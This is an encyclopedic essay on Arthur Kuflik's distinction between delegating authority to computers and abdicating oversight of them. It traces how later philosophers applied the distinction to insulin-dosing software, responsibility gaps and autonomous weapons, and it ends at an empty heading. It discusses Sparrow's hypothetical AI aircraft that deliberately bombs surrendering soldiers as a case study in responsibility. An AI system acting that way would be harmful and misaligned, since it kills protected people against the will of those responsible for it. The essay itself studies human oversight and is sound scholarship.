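# How Arthur Kuflik's "Computers in Control" has been used in debates on human control of AI

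## Kuflik's argument about giving authority to computers

Arthur Kuflik is a philosopher who works on bioethics and political philosophy. He has taught on Columbia University's master's programme in bioethics since 2010 (Columbia University, *Arthur Kuflik, PhD*). In 1999, while at the University of Vermont, he published *Computers in control: Rational transfer of authority or irresponsible abdication of autonomy?* in the first volume of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* (pp. 173–184). In it, he asked how far people may let computers make decisions for them. Weckert (2007) reprinted the article in full in the anthology *Computer Ethics*.

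Kuflik's argument depends on the subtitle's distinction between delegation and abdication. Delegation means giving a person or a machine authority over a task while keeping the duty to review the work and the power to take the authority back. Abdication means giving up that duty along with the task.

Kuflik draws three conclusions. First, computers can make up for people's limits of memory, speed and stamina, but they cannot free people from human fallibility, because fallible people build them. Second, people may defer to an expert, human or machine, as long as they stay ready to check whether the expert is doing what they authorised and to revoke the authority if it is not. Kuflik calls this duty "oversight responsibility". Third, because it can matter who does something as well as how it turns out, people should not hand over some parts of life to a machine, however good it is.

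Kuflik wrote about two kinds of computer. Some run other machines, such as trains, planes, factories and weapons. Others, the "expert systems" of the time, handle questions that people would otherwise decide, in areas such as medical diagnosis, economic management and criminal investigation. An institution can use an expert system only as an adviser, but Kuflik thought its advice might still come to be treated as authoritative, partly because people would rely on it as they rely on a human specialist, and partly because there would sometimes be nobody else to ask.

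Kuflik holds that the computer only carries out decisions that people made earlier about which factors count and how to work through them, and that those people bear the ultimate moral responsibility. The philosopher James Moor suggested to him that a program can evolve until its makers' original decisions have little to do with what it does. Kuflik answered in a note that people gave the program its capacity to evolve, so in some sense they are still responsible for what it does. In this brief reply, he identifies someone to hold responsible but doesn't address whether that person could have foreseen the program's behavior.

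### Six senses of "responsible"

Kuflik thinks it can be true but misleading to say that a computer is "responsible" for a decision, because the word has six senses. A hospital program that sets drug doses is not one of his examples, but it illustrates the differences between them well. Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026) tested one such program, GlucoTab, on thirty hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Graz, Austria (*Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*). The program calculates a starting daily dose of insulin from the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A physician confirms the daily total, and the program suggests a dose to the nurse after each blood-sugar reading. Doctors and nurses may overrule any of these doses. Suppose a hospital uses a program like this to set its insulin doses.

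| Sense | What it means | Who or what has it on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being the immediate cause of something, as a gale is of a fallen oak | The program: its figure leads to the injection |
| Functional role | Doing a job within a system, as the heart pumps blood | The program: it turns readings into doses |
| Moral accountability | Being open to a demand for reasons, and able to weigh other people's reasons, admit fault and make amends | People only |
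| Honorific | Being accountable and also taking proper care over one's effect on others | People only |
| Role | Justifiably holding a task that one is then bound to perform | People in full, the program in part |
| Oversight | Reviewing how someone or something else performs, and backing up, overriding or suspending it | People only |

The program might well print out its grounds for a dose, and Kuflik allows that a computer could explain itself, but accountability requires more than that. A physician who has ordered too much insulin can come to see that the patient's complaint was a better reason than her own, apologise, and try to put things right. The dosing program can do none of this. It is not irresponsible when it gets a dose wrong, because only something that people could hold responsible can be irresponsible. Kuflik adds that it would be a mistake "akin to racism" to decide in advance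 that only flesh and blood could ever qualify, so "people only" in the table is a judgment about this program and does not rule out later machines.

Kuflik describes role responsibility as a blend of functional role and moral accountability, which should mean that a computer can't have it, yet he also writes of people allocating it to computers and revoking it. On a charitable reading, the program takes over the function while whoever assigned the task remains accountable. Oversight is a special kind of role responsibility, so the same split applies. A second program could flag odd doses on the ward, but a person would still have to answer for deciding whether to keep using the first program.

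Kuflik's central question is how much of a functional or assigned role accountable people, acting responsibly, could allocate to a computer without reserving oversight for themselves. He thinks he can answer this without settling whether computers are conscious. He sets no maximum size for the role, but he argues that responsible people can never fully give up oversight.

### Two complaints against computer control

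One objection to letting a computer decide is that its makers are finite and fallible, though it may seem wrong not to let it if it decides more reliably than the best human. Kuflik supports the objection with testimony from software engineers, much of it from the late 1980s and 1990s. Nobody can test a large program exhaustively. Even one 100-line module had 38 million possible paths, 500,000 of which valid input could trigger. Bridges and engines tolerate small errors, but one wrong character in a control program sent the rocket carrying the Mariner I spacecraft off course and forced the destruction of both. Having several teams write the same program independently helps less than one would hope, because programmers often make the same mistakes.

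Kuflik's worst case is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine. An operator corrected a mistyped command, the software mishandled the correction, and a 66-year-old patient in Texas received a fatal overdose. When the man cried out, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik thinks staff should have been listening to the patient and ready to switch the machine off, though he does not think they should have delivered the radiation by hand.

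This shows that software fails in ways that testing misses. It is a weaker argument against using computers at all, since people fail too, and Kuflik does not take it that far. For now, he would limit computer control mostly to work where errors do not kill people. In dangerous work where continuous human control would be even less reliable than a computer's, he would let the computer take control but add a human override or backup. He even accepts a computer that performs worse than a person if its mistakes are harmless and the work is mind-numbing.

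Kuflik's most distinctive warning, which builds on his complaint about fallible makers, is that people make their own fallibility worse when they lean on programs until they lose touch with the human experience behind the programming. He takes his example from the engineer Henry Petroski. When engineers worked out stresses by hand, the labour limited how much they could analyse, and they built structures stronger than necessary. Design software lets them trim every part to the minimum weight. If the numerical model contains an error, an engineer with no feel for the structure will see nothing odd in the numbers. The insulin ward is a milder example. In the Graz trial, Aberer and colleagues counted 67 corrections to suggested mealtime doses, typically small reductions. Each correction required someone with her own idea of the right dose, and the trial took place on a specialist diabetes ward,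 where many people have that knowledge.

Kuflik's other objection applies even when the computer makes no mistakes. He imagines a system called "Gift-Perfect", which stores information about the people you love, works out what your mother lacks and would enjoy on her birthday, orders it and pays from your bank account. You only type a few words. The present may be just right, but most of the point of giving it is lost. Kuflik says effort alone would not restore the point, because a man can go to great lengths over a present that only he would like. The effort has to go into thinking about the other person. Similarly, a computer that solves a crossword faster than you has done nothing for you, because the whole point of a crossword is to solve it yourself.

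He uses these examples to argue against consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. The examples are persuasive about presents and puzzles. Their implications are less clear for choosing a drug dose or landing a plane, which hardly anyone wants to do for its own sake, and Kuflik claims only that there is "some limit" to what others can do on our behalf. For planes, weapons and hospitals, his argument depends mainly on oversight.

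### Override, review and the doctor

Kuflik's 1999 argument for oversight of computers extends the reasoning of his 1984 article "The Inalienability of Autonomy", which opposed surrendering one's moral judgment to other people. On his account, an autonomous person need not deliberate all the time or know everything herself. She may rely on someone better informed, as long as she can justify doing so. She keeps control of her life by staying alert, without much effort, to prominent signs that something has gone wrong, and by stepping back from time to time for a thorough review.

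Kuflik compares relying on a computer to relying on a doctor. A patient with a well-recommended physician takes the diagnosis and prescription largely on trust. If the physician turns up drunk, rambles about the distant past or prescribes something bizarre, the patient stops deferring, and needs no medical training to do so. Kuflik concludes that deferring to expertise is different from giving up one's judgment. The comparison illustrates the attitude he wants well, but it applies less well to detecting errors, because a dosing program shows no such obvious signs of impairment. A wrong number looks much like a right one, so catching errors depends more on the thorough review than it does with a doctor.

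Kuflik then considers the objection that if a computer flies a plane more safely than a pilot, people ought to hand over control with no option of taking it back. He replies by distinguishing subtle faults from gross ones. A pilot who thinks he could save 5 per cent on fuel should leave the computer alone, but one whose plane is heading into the side of Mount Baldy, near Los Angeles, should override it. A computer can be right more often than pilots across all flights and still be wrong more often than they are on the few where the pilot sees a mountain straight ahead. Someone suggested to him that, if the computer is so reliable, it is more likely that the pilot is hallucinating. Kuflik proposes that two crew members should have to agree before the override works, and points out that the pilot can ask everyone else on board what they see.

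The reply depends on people being able to recognise the gross cases and act in time. Kuflik notes that operators who have nothing to do except wait for a rare emergency become inattentive, and he says designers should give them real work in the meantime.

Kuflik uses the plane example to draw the distinction that matters most for the rest of his argument. "Situational override" is the power to reverse a single decision before it takes effect. Periodic review means looking at a machine's record at intervals and deciding whether it keeps its authority. People can have one of these without the other. Kuflik thinks an override for clearly defined emergencies is often wise. He concedes that in rare cases people might do better without one, but he doesn't concede this about review and the power to revoke a machine's authority.

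Readers can easily miss the distinction between oversight and the power to override, partly because Kuflik's first definition of oversight includes overriding. He says there that people may never fully give up oversight, and later narrows the claim to what he calls "background oversight". Weckert's introduction to the reprint describes the main conclusion as a demand that people always be able to override a computer's decisions, which is stronger than what the article defends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes the two powers and presents the doctor–patient relationship as Kuflik's guide to balancing them.

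A nurse who refuses one insulin dose recommended by a computer program is using case-by-case override. A committee that checks every few months how often patients' blood sugar fell too low, and decides whether to keep the program, is carrying out periodic review. Each catches faults that the other misses. A nurse will notice a dose ten times too large, but nobody will notice that doses are slightly too large for everyone with weak kidneys until someone adds up the cases. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) report a trial in three Shanghai hospitals where physicians checked the program's doses on their morning rounds. They adopted 752 of 760 doses, so they overrode only eight. Patients spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target blood-sugar range with the program and 73.6 per cent with senior physicians setting the doses,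 which met the trial's test for the program being no worse. A committee deciding whether to keep the program would need this comparison far more than the adoption count.

Kuflik argues that review is the one thing people cannot give away. To delegate a safety-critical task to a computer, people must be competent to judge its reliability and entitled to assign the task. Unless they have since lost their faculties, they are still competent to reassess it, and they are responsible for ending the arrangement if safety requires it. Moor and the philosopher John Ladd had already said something similar about keeping humans responsible.

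The inference works for people who did judge the system before delegating to it. A hospital that bought its dosing program on the seller's word never had the competence to judge it, and on Kuflik's premises should not have delegated. A harder problem is that his exception for people who lose their faculties does not cover people who keep them but lose the skill. His own warning about losing touch with human experience is a reason to expect that loss after long reliance on a machine. A hospital could delegate responsibly and find ten years later that nobody on the staff can tell a good dose from a bad one. Review remains possible only if someone deliberately maintains that skill, and Kuflik does not say who should.

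Kuflik says that the reasons against giving irrevocable authority to a machine also count against giving it to a fellow human. He traces the opposite view, which he considers an error, to Plato's *Republic*, where finding the greatest expert seems to justify obeying that expert unconditionally. In an epilogue, he imagines machines that hope, love and care, and that unfailingly do what is just and kind. The argument from fallibility does not apply to such machines, and he admits that he is unsure what people ought to do. He wonders whether a decent person's task was ever to bring about perfect deeds by perfect beings, and suggests that it may be the simpler one of leading one's own life honestly, justly and kindly, and encouraging the same in anyone else who is capable of it.

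## What writers who cite Kuflik take from him

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has published two entries called *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, which cite Kuflik for different things. Kari Gwen Coleman wrote the first, whose final version dates from August 2004. Merel Noorman's entry replaced it in July 2012, and she revised hers in February 2023. Coleman uses Kuflik's central question to frame a whole section on handing decisions to computers. Noorman cites him in parentheses while discussing whether computers can be moral agents, a question Kuflik mostly set aside.

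### Two encyclopedia entries

Coleman asks whether people can responsibly give decision-making power to computers. She starts from Kuflik's six senses of "responsible" and later reports his distinction between case-by-case override and periodic review. She also cites him among the writers who would have people reconsider whether to use a computer at all. She writes that those who oversee a computer must accept responsibility for the decision to use it, and that they may exercise that responsibility by revoking the decision. This is delegation in Kuflik's sense, so Coleman uses his distinction in her own argument.

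Coleman also cites Kuflik on accountability, meaning who has to answer for what happened. She groups him with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum as writers who care more about this than about legal liability, which concerns who pays and who gets punished. *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Coleman 2004) describes John Snapper's proposal for something like malpractice insurance for computers. Courts could hold a computer liable in civil cases, the insurance would pay the victims, and rising premiums would push owners to improve their systems. A hospital with such a policy could compensate every patient who received a bad dose, but on Kuflik's view somebody would still have to answer for keeping the program in use.

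In her entry, Coleman quotes Kuflik as writing that humans "should not altogether abdicate their oversight responsibility" and cites page 194, but the published article ends on page 184 and does not contain the sentence. She may have worked from a draft. The published article limits the claim to "background" oversight, a qualification missing from her quotation.

Noorman cites Kuflik in parentheses, along with Deborah Johnson and Sven Nyholm, after a sentence about critics who deny that computers can have the capacities that make people moral agents, such as mental states, intentionality and empathy. Before this, she presents philosophers who think a computer could qualify as a moral agent. Daniel Dennett would hold a computer responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires. John Sullins thinks a robot nurse would be a full moral agent if it did a human nurse's work unsupervised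 and understood its duties.

Noorman's parenthetical citation fits Kuflik's position loosely at best. On machine consciousness, he cites Roger Penrose for the case against and Dennett for the case in favour, without taking a side. In his second-to-last note he says that nothing in his argument rules out computers becoming moral agents, though "they are not there yet". A reader who knew Kuflik only from Noorman's citation would take him for an opponent of machine agency and learn nothing about his views on delegation or review.

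Kuflik's argument bears more directly on other parts of Noorman's entry. She describes how governments automated decisions on student loans, benefits and speeding fines. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis found that discretion shifted from the officials who deal with citizens towards the managers and computer experts who turn the rules into algorithms. If Kuflik is right, those managers and experts also took on a duty to review.

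Noorman also describes Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders's proposal to call artificial agents accountable without calling them responsible. People could then deal with a badly behaved program directly, by modifying or deleting it, even when they could not work out which human was to blame. Kuflik uses "accountable" in almost the opposite way, applying it only to people for now. In his terms, people who delete a bad program are withdrawing its authority, and they are accountable for that decision and for not making it sooner. Johnson objects to Floridi and Sanders that treating computers as independent moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. Kuflik is closer to that objection than to the claim for which Noorman cites him and Johnson together.

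### Kuflik beside Moor, Ladd and Lenman

The part of Weckert's 39-chapter anthology called "What Computers Should Not Do" contains three chapters: James Moor's 1979 essay, Kuflik's article, and a 2001 essay by the philosopher James Lenman. Weckert traces the debate to Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The question was whether people should keep computers out of some uses that are harmless or even beneficial. Weckert quotes Kuflik on "abdication" but, in keeping with his overstated summary, applies the word to giving up the power to override.

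Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, rejects three rules that would forbid computers to make any decision that people want to make, that people make better, or that people cannot override. He argues against the third rule by imagining computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, while accidents rise sharply whenever somebody takes the wheel. He thinks there would then be a persuasive moral argument for removing the override. He would never let computers decide only one kind of question, the choice of basic goals and values and the priorities among them, because people want computers to work for human ends and there are no further ends by which to judge the basic ones.

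Kuflik noticed that Moor's attack on overriding seemed to challenge his view, and replied that they agree. He was largely right. Moor says that people have a "continuing responsibility" to ask how anyone has shown the computer to be competent and why, given their values, using it is better than using a person. This is almost the same as periodic review. Kuflik thought they might still differ over Moor's worry that computers will dehumanise life, which he took to resemble his own point about letting a machine choose a present. But Moor's closing pages suggest that the two are closer on this point than Kuflik realised. Moor traces the worry to responsibility, since nobody can sue a computer and economic pressure may lead people to stop asking whether it does its job well. He even considers it dehumanising for people to make decisions that computers should make.

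Moor and Kuflik differ in their reasons. Moor judges computer decision-making by its results. Suppose a hospital committee suspends a good dosing program after every bad week, and patients do worse as a result. Moor's argument against the override would seem to count against the committee too. Kuflik could tell the committee to review the program less often or more competently, but he could not tell it to give up the power to revoke the program's authorisation, since in his view the people who authorised the program stay responsible for it.

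Moor's essay also helps clarify what a reviewer should look at, which Kuflik leaves vague. The record of decisions is enough when the standard of success is clear, as in picking winning horses, but the reviewer also needs the reasons when experts disagree about the right answer. Moor's example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. A hospital could not tell from that percentage alone whether the rest were dangerous mistakes or ordinary differences of opinion, so a reviewer would have to read the explanations.

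John Ladd, whose 1989 chapter Coleman summarises, thought that computers suit work requiring fast and accurate processing over long unbroken periods, and that people do better where surprises are likely. He wanted people to be able to take back control wherever a computer's error could be disastrous. Moor's cars are a counterexample, since driving is plainly such a case and the deaths are caused by people taking back control. Kuflik stands between the two, since he would do without an emergency override only in rare cases. According to Coleman, Moor, Ladd, Kuflik, Nissenbaum and the philosopher William Bechtel all agree that responsible people cannot hand over all responsibility to computers. They do, but their agreement is limited, since Moor, Ladd and Kuflik disagree about overriding, and Bechtel thinks a computer could be responsible for its own decisions.

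Ladd also used the vocabulary of Kuflik's subtitle ten years before him. Coleman quotes Ladd's remark on the illusion that "we have 'delegated' or 'abdicated' our decision-making powers to computers". Ladd uses both verbs for the same mistake, thinking that the machine now bears the responsibility people used to bear. For Kuflik, only abdicating is a mistake. He cites the same chapter, but for the remark that computers need no sleep or coffee breaks, and does not credit Ladd with the pair of words.

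Lenman's essay, *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, does not mention Kuflik, though Weckert notes that it comes close to Kuflik's example of the computer-chosen gift. In Lenman's story, machines take over one human activity after another. By 2100 a composing program has stored 24 million hours of superb music. Later, people can talk to software that passes for a friend, although it has no youthful misadventures to recount and does not care about anyone's pay rise. By 2600 most homes are empty. Lenman argues that the value of many goods depends partly on their being made by people, and on our contributing something ourselves.

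Lenman also tries to extend the point from presents and crosswords to ordinary products. He imagines a reader who asks why it should matter whether people or machines built her car. He replies with the example of a tiny society that needs less and less labour to feed itself. It could let a few people do all the work and share the food equally, or have everyone work shorter hours. Lenman thinks shorter hours are better even for those who would otherwise be idle, because people respect themselves more when they have helped to make what they eat. He then treats everything a person consumes in a lifetime as one enormous meal, with the car as part of it. He concedes that the difference may seem very small for a single car.

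This is a reasonable argument about who should have work, but oversight would not resolve Lenman's worry, because a society could carefully review every machine and still leave most of its members with nothing to contribute.

Coleman's entry contains a more public example of Kuflik's third conclusion, that it can matter who does something. H. S. Thompson argued in 2001 that computers should not be given the job of judging people, for instance in court, unless they could recognise that they share in humanity with the person before them. Otherwise, he thought, they would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for the verdict. A defendant may well care about compassion and responsibility even if the computer's verdicts are more accurate.

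### Who does the checking at work

Kuflik writes mostly about a single autonomous person who relies on an expert and stays ready to stop doing so. Other writers have looked at people who use computers at work, often without having chosen them. Their conclusions sometimes resemble his, but this does not show that they drew on him.

Mary Cummings gives a reason why such people may not stay ready. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she argues that the interface of a system that can harm people may create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets users detach themselves ethically from their actions. This detachment gets worse when they see the interface as a legitimate authority. If Cummings is right, the authority that Kuflik expected computer advice to acquire also weakens the motive for review, because people who don't feel responsible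 for a bad result have less reason to look for one.

Jeroen van den Hoven put the difficulty more strongly, calling people "epistemically enslaved" when they have to act on a system's information and are in no position to question it. A 1994 essay of his, also in Weckert's anthology, discusses the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 while using the Aegis combat system. Noorman puts the death toll at 290. Van den Hoven argued that it is doubtful whether people are responsible for what they do with a system this hard to understand, and that the poor design of Aegis had reduced its users' autonomy.

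Rooksby (2009) replied to Kuflik in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which had published his paper ten years earlier. She argues that epistemic enslavement is very common and does not automatically destroy a person's intellectual or moral autonomy, so it is a poor guide to who is responsible when an expert system contributes to a disaster. Her conclusion fits Kuflik's account well, since he too allows autonomous people to depend on experts when they can justify it.

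Noorman adds a detail about the Vincennes that suggests users' inability to question a system was only part of the problem. Two other warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Neither disputed the cruiser's identification, because their captains believed that Aegis gave the cruiser's crew information they themselves lacked. Much like Kuflik's pilot who sees the mountain ahead, these officers had good evidence of their own, but they deferred anyway.

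If dependence is as common as Rooksby says, most employees who trust a system are justified only because someone else has tested it. On a hospital ward, the hospital does that testing. The hospital, not the nurse on a night shift, chose the dosing program, holds the records of thousands of doses, and can withdraw the program. Kuflik derives the duty to review a system from being competent to judge it and entitled to assign it a task, so his premises place the duty mainly on the organisation. The nurse does not abdicate that authority by relying on the program, because she never had it, but she can still refuse a dose that looks wrong and report it.

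K. Cass divided up these duties in a 1996 analysis of expert systems that Coleman summarises. Managers must make sure that information about possible problems flows freely. The specialist whose knowledge goes into the system must state its limits, and must refuse to take part if those limits are too serious. A user who knows the field can assess the advice critically, while a novice has to rely on the system's help and explanation features. An employer who orders staff to follow the advice whatever they think makes them less responsible, because they no longer act voluntarily. Kuflik's account lacks this last point. Such an order can take away employees' power to override the system without any change to the software.

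*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also ties oversight to roles. It treats overseeing an AI system as fulfilling a forward-looking duty, so no separate theory is needed to settle who is responsible when oversight fails. Blame for a harm is limited by the duties people had beforehand. Kuflik likewise classed oversight as a form of role responsibility. The approach works well where an organisation has assigned the role. If a hospital has given nobody the job of reviewing its dosing program, then by Kuflik's argument whoever authorised the program still has that duty, at least if the hospital was competent to judge the program when it adopted it. Without his argument, it could seem that nobody had the duty and so nobody is to blame.

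## Responsibility gaps, autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

Kuflik's argument shows who has to answer for the harm when an organisation adopts a machine it was not competent to judge, or stops checking it. It is less clear who, if anyone, has to answer when nobody did anything wrong. Kuflik dealt only briefly with Moor's case of a program that evolves away from its makers' decisions. Five years later, in the same journal, Andreas Matthias built an entire argument on such machines. He does not cite Kuflik, so the comparison below is not his.

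### Matthias and the learning machine

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
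3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often people cannot supervise it either, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
5. Nobody, therefore, is responsible for some of the harm it does.

In one of his examples, lift software that learns a building's traffic by trial and error leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will approach the minimum over time, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed the error like an ordinary bug, because the software learns by making errors.

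The argument mostly does not apply to Kuflik's expert systems because, according to Matthias, people can inspect and correct their explicit rules at any time. With a neural network, people can only infer what it has learned by running test cases, and a network that continues to learn keeps changing after it is tested. This is a serious problem for Kuflik, because periodic review relies on a machine's record to predict how it will behave.

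The fourth premise weakens his position less. If it is true, nobody can watch every decision, but the owner of the lifts can still count long waits each month and switch the learning off. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee against an error. That is true, but we hold a bus company responsible for employing a driver even though we don't demand a guarantee that he will never make an error.

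Matthias's opening example also suggests that learning is not the only source of the gap. A NASA technician steers a Mars vehicle by radio through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The vehicle had learned nothing, yet Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Harm for which nobody is responsible is an old problem, and learning machines may simply make it much more common.

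### Sparrow's bombed column

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow considers who could be charged in the aircraft's case and rejects every candidate.

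The designers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they could not have predicted or controlled its choice of target. The commanding officer sent it into battle, but if it really selects its own targets, she would be answering for a decision she did not make. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people take seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their officers do not fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do.

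Matthias thought that people could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt their morals and laws. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. In his view, a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, and killing people when no one can be responsible treats them "like vermin".

His case for excusing the officer is the weakest part of the argument. He accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He excuses her only if the weapon could choose in some fuller sense, which he admits "must remain somewhat mysterious". Anyone who thinks, as Kuflik did, that a program carries out what people set in motion will want that sense explained before excusing the officer.

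### What oversight can and cannot answer

Kuflik wrote before both of them, so a reply on his behalf has to start from his premises. That reply would focus on the decision to use the weapon rather than on the strike. Whoever authorised the weapon answers for authorising it and for any failure to review it. An inquiry into the bombing in Sparrow's example would ask who tested the weapon, what the officer and her superiors knew about how it treats surrendering troops, whether it had done anything similar before, and why it was still in service.

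Matthias allows for this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that "a different point". For Kuflik it would be close to the main point. The comparison with child soldiers also supports Kuflik, because people readily blame an officer for arming a child, even though they may hesitate to blame him for the shooting of a particular person.

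This reply fails when everybody has been careful. Suppose an army tests a weapon thoroughly, keeps it away from places where surrender is likely, examines every strike and finds nothing wrong, and the weapon then bombs a surrendering column. Oimann's (2023) survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, describes "hard cases" in which harm occurs though no human acted intentionally or carelessly. On Kuflik's account, there are still people for an inquiry to question, but they had good reasons for what they did. They can give the victims' families an explanation and amends, if that is what the families are owed, but none of them is a culprit.

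### Himmelreich on the commander's control

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have the control relevant to responsibility. He does not cite Kuflik. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if some order she could give would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in any of them without that order. A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound meets this standard. If she orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control which targets it hits, because it would have picked others in slightly different circumstances. She does control the broader outcome that the drone goes out and bombs some targets or none.

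Himmelreich uses two examples to show that this control is enough for responsibility, although it sounds like control over very little because it covers everything the drone might do. In the first, a killer operates a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. He controls whether one of them dies but not which, yet he is plainly responsible. The killer has bad intentions, so the second example uses someone who doesn't. A mountain-rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the risk, and the climber and a ranger die. She may not deserve blame, but people can fairly ask her to explain why she took the risk.

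Himmelreich also thinks commanders can foresee enough to be answerable. Neither humans nor machines distinguish perfectly between legitimate and illegitimate targets, and armies test weapons to find out how often they fail. His argument closes the gap in answerability but leaves open when a commander is also to blame. It also leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk she took.

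This supplies what Kuflik's note on evolving programs left out. Himmelreich argues that because people control the risk, they can be responsible for behaviour they could not foresee. Kuflik's duty of review adds to this account, because Himmelreich's commander decides only once, whereas a real weapon flies many missions and its users learn more about the risk from each one. She may be able to excuse the first wrongful strike by saying that the tests gave no sign of it, but she can't excuse the third that way.

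Sparrow might still object that bereaved relatives are entitled to know the reasons for a death. The commander can tell them why she took the risk, but she had no reason to kill their family member in particular. The same is true of an officer whose artillery shell goes astray.

### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners have mostly discussed autonomous weapons in terms of meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough control over a system to be responsible for what it does. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, according to Wood (2026), who notes that the UN's expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross still used the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons* in November 2026. That week in Geneva, the 128 states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional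 Weapons failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), although Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to work out what "meaningful human control" should mean. They name Kuflik once, in a list of earlier writers on responsibility for computers, and complain that this literature had ignored what philosophers of free will say about control. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human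 control.

They call one of them tracking. It requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on, such as whether children are near a target. Good results are not enough, because a system can produce them by responding to something irrelevant. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

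The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her to account for it. It is not enough for different people to understand each part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They all mean well, but none of them is in a position to prevent the accident.

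A hypothetical naval gun illustrates how Kuflik's test differs. The gun shoots down incoming missiles and holds fire whenever an airliner might be in the way, as the navy wants. Its chief engineer knows its limits and accepts that people would blame her if it failed. The navy tested the gun when it was installed, but nobody has reviewed its record in the ten years since. The gun seems to meet both conditions, yet by Kuflik's standard the navy has abdicated its responsibility by failing to review it, even if the gun has never made a mistake.

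Over ten years, airlines change their routes and enemies change their missiles, so the gun may stop responding to the right things without anyone noticing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users should check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that its responsiveness must be verifiable. They would probably want the gun retested, but neither condition sets an interval for doing so.

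Review can also miss flaws. A committee that checked the wolf classifier every winter might find it accurate and keep it, which would satisfy Kuflik at least until the classifier mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf. Reviewers need to know why a system gets its answers right, as Moor had said about cases where experts disagree.

### One wrongful strike in 200

Kuflik argues that people can occasionally do without an override but never without review. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in 200 of a weapon's strikes is wrongful, at random, and that a committee reviews the record every 500 strikes. On average, 2.5 wrongful strikes (500 ÷ 200) will occur before the committee first meets. More frequent meetings lower that average, as these figures for the same imaginary weapon show.

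| Strikes before the first review | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 92% |

But a committee that meets after 50 strikes has little evidence to judge by. It has a 78 per cent chance of seeing a clean record, and would still have about a 60 per cent chance if the weapon were twice as bad. It will probably let the weapon stay in use, and the expected total will rise to 2.5 over the next 450 strikes. Review cannot help the people who have already died, and it prevents further deaths only when it leads somebody to change or withdraw the weapon.

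Periodic review is therefore not enough by itself where harm is irreversible. A hospital committee that finds doses slightly too high can often correct them before anyone suffers lasting damage, but a committee reviewing air strikes meets after people have been killed. The army should not necessarily use human crews instead, though. If they make one wrongful strike in 100, the same 500 strikes will include five on average, and Moor, who judges by results, would choose the weapon.

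For dangerous work, Kuflik wanted an override or backup in addition to review. An operator who stopped four in five wrongful strikes would cut the expected number from 2.5 to 0.5. To do so, she would need time to check and would have to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Where she has no time, people have to put protections for the first victims in place before launch.

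### Limits set in advance

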